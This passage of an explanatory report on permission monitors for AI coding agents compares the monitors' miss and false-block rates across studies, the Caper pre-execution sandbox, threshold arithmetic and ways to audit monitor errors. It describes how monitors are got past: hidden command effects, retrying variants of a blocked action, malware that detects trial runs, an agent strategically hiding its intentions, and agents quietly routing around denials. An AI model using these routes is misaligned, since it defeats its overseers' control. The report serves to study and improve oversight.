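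The monitor was stricter when a request concerned live systems or shared code. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. Overall, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any checks. A difference of four tasks, with one run each, could easily be due to chance.

### Rules that nobody had stated

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). They set up Codex so that its monitor also checked changes inside the sandbox. Claude Code's monitor missed 54% of unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Again, none of the monitors showed a statistically significant ability to tell unauthorised actions from authorised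 ones.

To recognise an action as unauthorised, the monitors would have needed to know the rule it broke. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, that rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files to delete. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own.

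A monitor that can't see who owns the files would have to block deletion of the user's own files in order to block such a deletion. That is a drawback of blocking it as a precaution, which one could otherwise defend because the user never authorised deleting other people's files.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits of the task, such as whose files the agent could delete and where in the system. They had the monitors judge the same actions again.

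| | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False positive rate, original request | False positive rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both types of error fell for all three products, though the drop in Codex's false positives could be chance. The Claude Code results come from only 24 unauthorised actions, and the monitor missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs on the original requests. Small differences between products are therefore meaningless, but this variation can't explain a drop from 16 misses to 2.

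Stronger models helped much less than clearer requests. A more capable monitor model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Showing monitors the results of earlier commands reduced misses only when the limits were stated clearly. Across ten model settings, the miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% with command results added. With the limits stated, it was 9%, and adding command results reduced it to 2%. A monitor needs both the rule that only Alex's jobs may be cancelled and information about which jobs are Alex's. Anthropic withholds command results from its monitor, which protects it from planted instructions but makes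 some of these cases impossible to judge correctly.

Some of Codex's remaining misses, as judged by the answer key, were actions that a company might reasonably decide to allow. When the limits were stated, its monitor gave 30 unauthorised actions of medium risk a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

The clearer requests also changed what the agents did. When all three agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs included an unauthorised action. The limits came from the answer key, though, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some restrictions and get others wrong, and the study didn't test how well monitors work when that happens.

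*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports similar evidence. Beno's company sells a monitor that scores each action against many rules at once. On artificial data, adding examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules raised recall for all 23 models tested and reduced false positives for 21. With the short rules, one of the best models wrongly matched a rule only 2.5% of the time, but because it checked 23 rules per action, it interrupted 31% of harmless actions. Adding the examples reduced interruptions to 5% of harmless actions. The examples spelled out distinctions that language models had used to label the data, so part of the gain is just closer agreement with those labels.

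### Commands whose effects are hidden

Even a precise request doesn't help if the monitor can't tell what a command will do. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but a file in the project determines what gets deleted, and that file could specify the program's source code instead.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper first saves a copy of the working environment and cuts off the network. It then runs the command, records which files changed and what the command tried to send, and gives a short report to a language model. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

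The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a monitor that sees only the command can't tell the two apart. The table compares the same model's decisions when it had different information.

| Information for the monitor | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
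|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The monitor prevented slightly more harm when it predicted the effects than when it observed them, but it still blocked most of the harmless tools. It could tell the twins apart only when it observed the effects. Reclaimed slurs pose a similar problem in content moderation, because a classifier can't separate friendly from hostile uses when the words are the same.

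Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in monitor with Caper reduced the rate of harmful outcomes on these tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the harm was less often hidden, the rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with one of OpenAI's smaller models as the monitor, so these figures don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. The figures also include harm from commands the agent could run without permission, so they are not miss rates.

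Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, such as an email or a change to a remote database, so it has to prevent or simulate those actions. Malicious software could also detect the trial run and avoid doing harm until it ends. The tests didn't include an attacker who tried this.

### Why the rates differ so much

The next table covers only actions that a monitor checked. The miss rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report for their own products are far lower than those in the outside tests.

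| Product and test | Dangerous actions in the test | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic, March | 52 real ones that somebody had noticed | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Claude Code, Ji and colleagues | 91 on ambiguous requests | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Code, Yang and colleagues | 24 on ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |
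| Codex, OpenAI | artificial overstepping | 10% | about 0.9% or less |
| Codex, Yang and colleagues | 84 on ambiguous requests | 93% | 10% |

For false positives, the two measurements differ mainly in how hard the harmless actions are to tell from forbidden ones. Most of an agent's everyday actions look nothing like a forbidden action, but nearly every permitted action in AmPermBench closely resembles one. The rates of 0.4% and 32% are compatible if about one in a hundred real actions is as ambiguous as those in the benchmark and the monitor almost never blocks the rest. Anthropic's figure may also include actions that skip the monitor, because the company describes the 10,000 only as real actions by its employees' agents. If so, the rate among checked actions is higher.

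The miss rates differ mainly because the tests use different definitions of danger. Anthropic used cases where a person saw that the agent had gone too far, and commands it chose because they were clearly dangerous. In AmPermBench, an action counts as unauthorised if it touches any target outside the permitted set, even when the request never mentioned that limit. As Ji and colleagues stress, their results don't contradict the 17%, because they measured a different kind of work.

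The two studies also tested different versions of auto mode. Ji and colleagues tested it in April, before Anthropic strengthened it, and Yang and colleagues tested a later version with a newer model as the monitor. The fall in misses from 70% to 54% may reflect those improvements, but the two agents also attempted different actions. A better comparison would test both versions on the same actions.

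Nobody has published how often real users make requests as vague as those in AmPermBench, so neither 17% nor 70% is a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous actions the monitor lets through in everyday use.

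## Choosing a monitor's threshold in the light of the moderation record

Whoever sets a monitor's threshold is deciding how many false blocks to accept in order to prevent one miss. Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless action, m the cost of letting a dangerous one run, and p the probability that a particular action is dangerous. Blocking the action has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, because the block is a mistake only if the action is harmless. Letting it run has an expected cost of pm. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)c < pm, which rearranges to:

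p > c / (c + m)

If a miss and a false block are equally bad, the monitor should block anything that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either error.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve credit card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these numbers, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and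 a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%. It will therefore refuse some large payments that are probably legitimate.

Agents' actions differ in the same way, so a single threshold for all of them would be a mistake. When Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions, overwriting a scratch file scored 0 out of 10, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Anthropic also lists actions that its monitor should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to outsiders. In effect, it treats m as unlimited for those actions.

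### A million gated actions

A gated action runs only if the monitor approves it. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000,000 gated actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor has the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Misses | 7 | 17 |
| False blocks | 85,000 | 4,000 |
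| Share of blocks that are right | 0.1% | 2% |

The second stage prevents about 81,000 false blocks and lets about 10 more dangerous actions through. That is about 7,800 false blocks prevented for each extra miss, so the second stage is worth having only if a miss does less harm than 7,800 false blocks. The monitor as a whole makes about 48 false blocks for each dangerous action it stops, so it is worth having only if a miss does more harm than 48 false blocks.

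If a false block wastes ten seconds of somebody's time, 48 of them waste 8 minutes and 7,800 waste about 22 hours. By that measure, a company could reasonably skip the second stage for the most damaging kinds of action, such as those that could destroy its customer database, and keep it for the rest, such as those that could destroy an afternoon's work.

The figure of 100 dangerous actions is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

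| Dangerous actions per million | Share of blocks that are right | False blocks per dangerous action stopped | False blocks the second stage prevents per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 480 | 78,000 |
| 100 | 2% | 48 | 7,800 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 4.8 | 780 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 0.5 | 77 |

The case for the second stage gets stronger as dangerous actions get rarer. Two companies that agree on how bad each kind of error is should still choose different settings if their agents do different work.

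OpenAI's figures for Codex suggest a rough ceiling for the base rate of dangerous requests. In the sample that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the monitor denied 7 of 720 requests to leave the sandbox. If it catches 90% of dangerous requests and all seven denials were right, about 1.1% of the requests were dangerous. The true share could be far lower if some of the denials were wrong.

The estimate of 7,800 false blocks prevented per extra miss is also uncertain because it relies on Anthropic's 52 test cases. In those cases, the second stage raised the miss rate by about 10 percentage points. The estimate would be about 16,000 if the true increase were 5 points, and about 4,000 if it were 20.

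The formula also leaves out the possibility that users annoyed by false blocks may switch the monitor off. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who turned to Codex's unrestricted mode out of frustration with approval prompts. In the example, the first stage alone stops 93 dangerous actions instead of 83. But if its extra false blocks drove users to move more than 11% of their work to unmonitored sessions, this stricter setting would stop fewer than 83.

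### When most alarms are false

Security researchers have faced the same problem in detecting break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every break-in can wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, the same share as in the auto mode example. Axelsson expected that people would ignore the alarms if so few were real.

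This is less of a problem for a monitor that blocks actions, because the agent deals with most of the false alarms and doesn't get tired of them. A precision of 2% is much more harmful when every alarm goes to a person.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that examine an agent's finished session and alert an analyst if an attacker seems to have taken control. One detector gave a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one about 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

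Published tests can hide the problem. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

A threshold chosen on one kind of work may also fail on another. Detectors trained on one set of agent sessions did no better than chance on a second set, which involved mostly different tools. A monitor based on a language model, trained on neither set, did much better at ranking the sessions. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, about 90% of the monitor's alerts would be false when it used an openly available model and its standard decision rule.

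A monitor's score has to reflect the real base rate before it can be compared with c/(c + m). Suppose a monitor's scores are accurate on a test set in which half of the actions are dangerous, and it gives an action a 90% chance of being dangerous. If only 1 in 10,000 real actions is dangerous, Elkan's formula for converting a score to a different base rate turns that 90% into about 0.09%. Blocking the action is then right only if a miss does more harm than about 1,100 false blocks. The formula assumes that the harmless actions in the test resemble those in real use, and that the dangerous ones do too. If they don't, the converted probability can be far off, as the large effect of attack-like sessions on precision shows.

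### How false blocks add up

If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.4% and its mistakes are independent, a session of 200 harmless gated actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines a monitor's false alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any point in a safe sequence, not at a single step.

A monitor's mistakes probably aren't independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a detector for agents that leak information, reports that false flags cluster in particular sessions. With an average of 0.8 false blocks per 200-action session, the share of affected sessions could range from 0.4%, if the monitor blocked every action in a few sessions and none in the others, to 80%, if it never made more than one mistake per session. A company has to count affected sessions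 directly because it can't calculate their share from the false-block rate per action.

False blocks also do more harm when they cluster. A single one forces a retry, but three in a row or twenty in a session make auto mode prompt the user. The first stage alone would make about 17 false blocks in 200 harmless actions, so it would often halt long sessions. The 85,000 false blocks in the example would then do more harm than 85,000 retries, which strengthens the case for the second stage.

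If every alarm stops the agent, the threshold for raising an alarm has to be stricter, so the monitor catches less. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, a threshold set to limit the number of wrongly stopped sessions caught only 26% of the leaking sessions by their first leak.

*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, compared the losses from acting on alarms with the losses from never intervening. In one test, the monitor detected 88% of failures and raised false alarms in 7.25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Acting on the alarms would have reduced losses only if the false alarm rate had been about 1% or less. In a second test, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. The same calculation for coding agents would require measuring the losses from retries, interruptions and damage.

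*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to set a threshold. A company can fix the highest false alarm rate it will accept and catch as much as possible within that limit, or it can assign values to benefits and harms and maximise the difference. A limit is easier to check and lets the company avoid stating how bad a miss is compared with a false block, but choosing one still implies a view on this. If 100 in a million actions are dangerous, a company that prefers auto mode's two stages to the first one alone is acting as if a miss is no worse than 7,800 false blocks.

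### Telling a reviewer what its mistakes cost

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor can set its own threshold once it is told how bad a miss would be. The study used four AI code reviewers and 720 patches, or proposed code changes, half of which had failed an automated test. The reviewers had to estimate each patch's chance of failure and then accept or reject it.

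One version of the instructions treated both errors as equally bad. Another treated accepting a bad patch as 10 times as bad as rejecting a good one, so a reviewer should reject any patch with at least a 9.1% chance of failure. The new weighting should have changed the decisions but not the estimated chances of failure, because the patches and the evidence were the same. Yet the estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, which could explain the whole shift for one of the four reviewers. In 37 of 80 cases, Mistral's model gave exactly the threshold as its estimate, which it never did in the matching cases without the threshold.

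Under the 10:1 rule, the reviewers' decisions were worse than rejecting every patch. Each programming problem had one good and one bad patch, so rejecting both gave a loss of 1 unit. The reviewers' decisions gave losses of between 1.4 and 3.7 units. The reviewer with the best estimates when the instructions didn't mention losses had the largest loss when they did.

Kudum and colleagues then separated the two steps. They asked the reviewer only to estimate the risk, combined its estimate with a second model's score, and applied the threshold in ordinary code. With the two kinds of error weighted equally, this system accepted between 58% and 68% of patches. At 10:1, it rejected all of them, which avoided the reviewers' serious mistakes but made the system useless to programmers.

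The rejections result from the test set as much as from the 10:1 rule. Half of the patches were bad, and the scores weren't good enough to identify any whose risk was clearly below 9.1%. If dangerous actions were rare, the same rule would let almost everything run. For example, if 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, the monitor should block an action only on evidence that is about 1,000 times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one.

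The experiment is a reason to keep the relative harm of wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing an action out of a monitor's instructions, and to account for it afterwards when setting the threshold. Auto mode instead tells its first stage to lean toward blocking. Wording like this moves the threshold by an unknown amount, and only testing can measure the shift.

### Posts and agent actions compared

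| | Content moderation | AI monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices a false positive? | The affected user, usually at once | Often only the agent, which tries something else |
| Who notices a miss? | People who see the post, if they report it | The user, if something breaks; perhaps nobody, if data leaks |
| Can anyone undo a false positive? | Yes, but the user may have lost time, income or an audience | Yes, usually with a retry or the user's approval |
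| Can anyone undo a miss? | The platform can remove the post, but people have already seen it | Sometimes, from a backup; not after a leak |
| Does the overseen party adapt? | Some users change their wording or open new accounts | The agent receives the reason and changes its approach within the session |
| Does the second review share the first one's blind spots? | Often, because it uses the same policy and tools | Largely, because it has nearly the same instructions and the same information |

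Many false blocks draw no complaints, unlike wrongful removals. After four of the seven denials in OpenAI's sample, Codex found a safer way to continue without asking anyone. If some of those denials were wrong, the users probably never knew. A low number of overrides is therefore even weaker evidence of accuracy than a low number of appeals.

An agent monitor's misses are often harder to reverse than a content platform's, which is a reason for a lower threshold. Better tools could make more of them reversible. Caper, the system by Wu and colleagues that runs a command before judging it, deletes its saved copy of the files as soon as it approves the command. If it kept the copy for a day, some of its mistakes could be reversed, which would justify a higher threshold for damage to local files but not for leaked passwords.

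An agent can also get a dangerous action past a monitor by trying repeatedly. Suppose it tries three versions of the action and the monitor has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, at least one version gets through 43% of the time. In practice, a monitor that catches one version will often catch the others, so the real figure is probably between 17% and 43%. This is one reason for limits on repeated blocks. OpenAI also watches for attempts by Codex to game the monitor. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that strategically hides its intentions could still submit a request that looks harmless.

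The second stage of auto mode examines only what the first stage flagged, so it can cancel a correct block but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. Appeals by people whose posts were removed likewise don't reveal harmful posts that were left up. A check that uses different information would help more. Auto mode has such a check in a separate filter, which scans the material the agent reads for planted instructions. The monitor never sees that material.

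Content moderation offers lessons for monitoring AI agents because both involve the same arithmetic and incentives. Precision falls when violations are rare, complaints depend on who notices an error and bothers to object, and companies have a reason to publish their most flattering figure. YouTube also showed in 2020 that a company can deliberately accept more wrongful removals without the public being able to tell how much this reduced missed violations.

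The argument against applying platforms' thresholds to AI monitors is that the error rates, and some of the priorities, don't carry over. A developer can't infer from a 30% overturn rate for posts how many of a monitor's blocks are wrong. People disagree about what counts as hate speech, whereas a command's effects can often be observed, and a clearer request from the user can reduce both wrongful blocks and misses. A command can also be tested in a sandbox before it runs for real, which isn't possible with a post. A wrongful removal silences a person, while a wrongful block usually means only that an agent has to retry once. Free expression was part of the reason Meta decided in 2025 to risk more misses in exchange for fewer wrongful removals, but it hardly applies to an agent's command to delete a database. Developers of monitors should therefore borrow the methods for measuring errors,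 but not the platforms' thresholds.

### A record of a monitor's errors

To check a monitor's errors, a company would first have to record what happened after each block, including whether the agent found another way, the user overrode the block, or the task failed. The number of justified overrides would then be a minimum for the number of false blocks, just as the number of reversals on appeal is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals.

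Some overrides don't show that the monitor was wrong. If a user approves an action that the original request didn't mention, the monitor may have been right to block it at first, so the count should leave out such cases, as Agarwal and colleagues do for posts. Users may also approve something dangerous, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. Somebody who wasn't involved should re-judge a sample of the overrides.

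The company should also declare a target beforehand. A limit on the false positive rate, together with a minimum recall, would be more useful than the kind of precision target that suits a platform, because the monitor may still be well worth having when only 2% of its blocks are right, as in the example. Suppose the company promises to block at most 0.3% of harmless gated actions, or 3,000 in the example. Its 4,000 false blocks break that promise. But if users hear about only three in seven blocks, as in OpenAI's sample, they can override at most about 1,750, fewer than the 3,000 allowed. The overrides could therefore never reveal the failure, and Agarwal and colleagues would call the result uninformative.

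False blocks are easy to measure by sampling. If reviewers judged 400 randomly chosen blocks out of the roughly 4,100 and found about 98% of those 400 wrong, they could estimate the total number of false blocks to within about 60.

Misses are far harder to find. The monitor allowed about 996,000 actions in the example, and only 17 of them were dangerous, so reviewers would have to read about 59,000 randomly chosen actions to expect to find one miss. At a minute per action, that would take nearly 1,000 hours, and they would still have a 37% chance of finding none.

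Reviewers could reduce this work by using the results of auto mode's two stages. The first stage flagged about 81,000 of the allowed actions, which the second stage then cleared. These contain about 10 of the 17 misses, or one in 7,800, compared with about one in 139,000 among the other allowed actions. Reviewers could therefore sample the cleared actions much more heavily and weight the results to correct for this, as Wei and colleagues suggest for posts. They would still need to sample some of the others, because those contain the dangers that neither stage recognised.

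Planting test actions is the most practical way to measure misses. The company shows the monitor a dangerous action that will never run and records whether the monitor blocks it. If the monitor missed 170 of 1,000 such actions, the long-run miss rate for actions of that kind would be roughly 15% to 19%, a much narrower range than Anthropic's 52 real cases allow. How often dangerous actions occur in real use doesn't matter, because the testers decide how many to plant.

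Planted actions may be easier to recognise than real ones, so testers should base some of them on real incidents, including misses that reviewers found by random sampling. Testers should also plant harmless actions that look dangerous, because otherwise a monitor that blocked everything would pass. The safe twins that Wu and colleagues built are a good model.

Results from one kind of work may not apply to another, as Ji and colleagues showed with ambiguous requests. The record should give separate figures for each kind of task, for live and test systems, and for each version of the monitor. It should also include the share of sessions in which users had switched the monitor off, since it can't catch anything during those sessions.

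An outside organisation should keep some of the planted actions secret, or developers will end up fitting the monitor to the test. Anthropic has tried this with Apollo Research, which shared one set of successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen auto mode, and kept another set secret. On the secret set, the strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.
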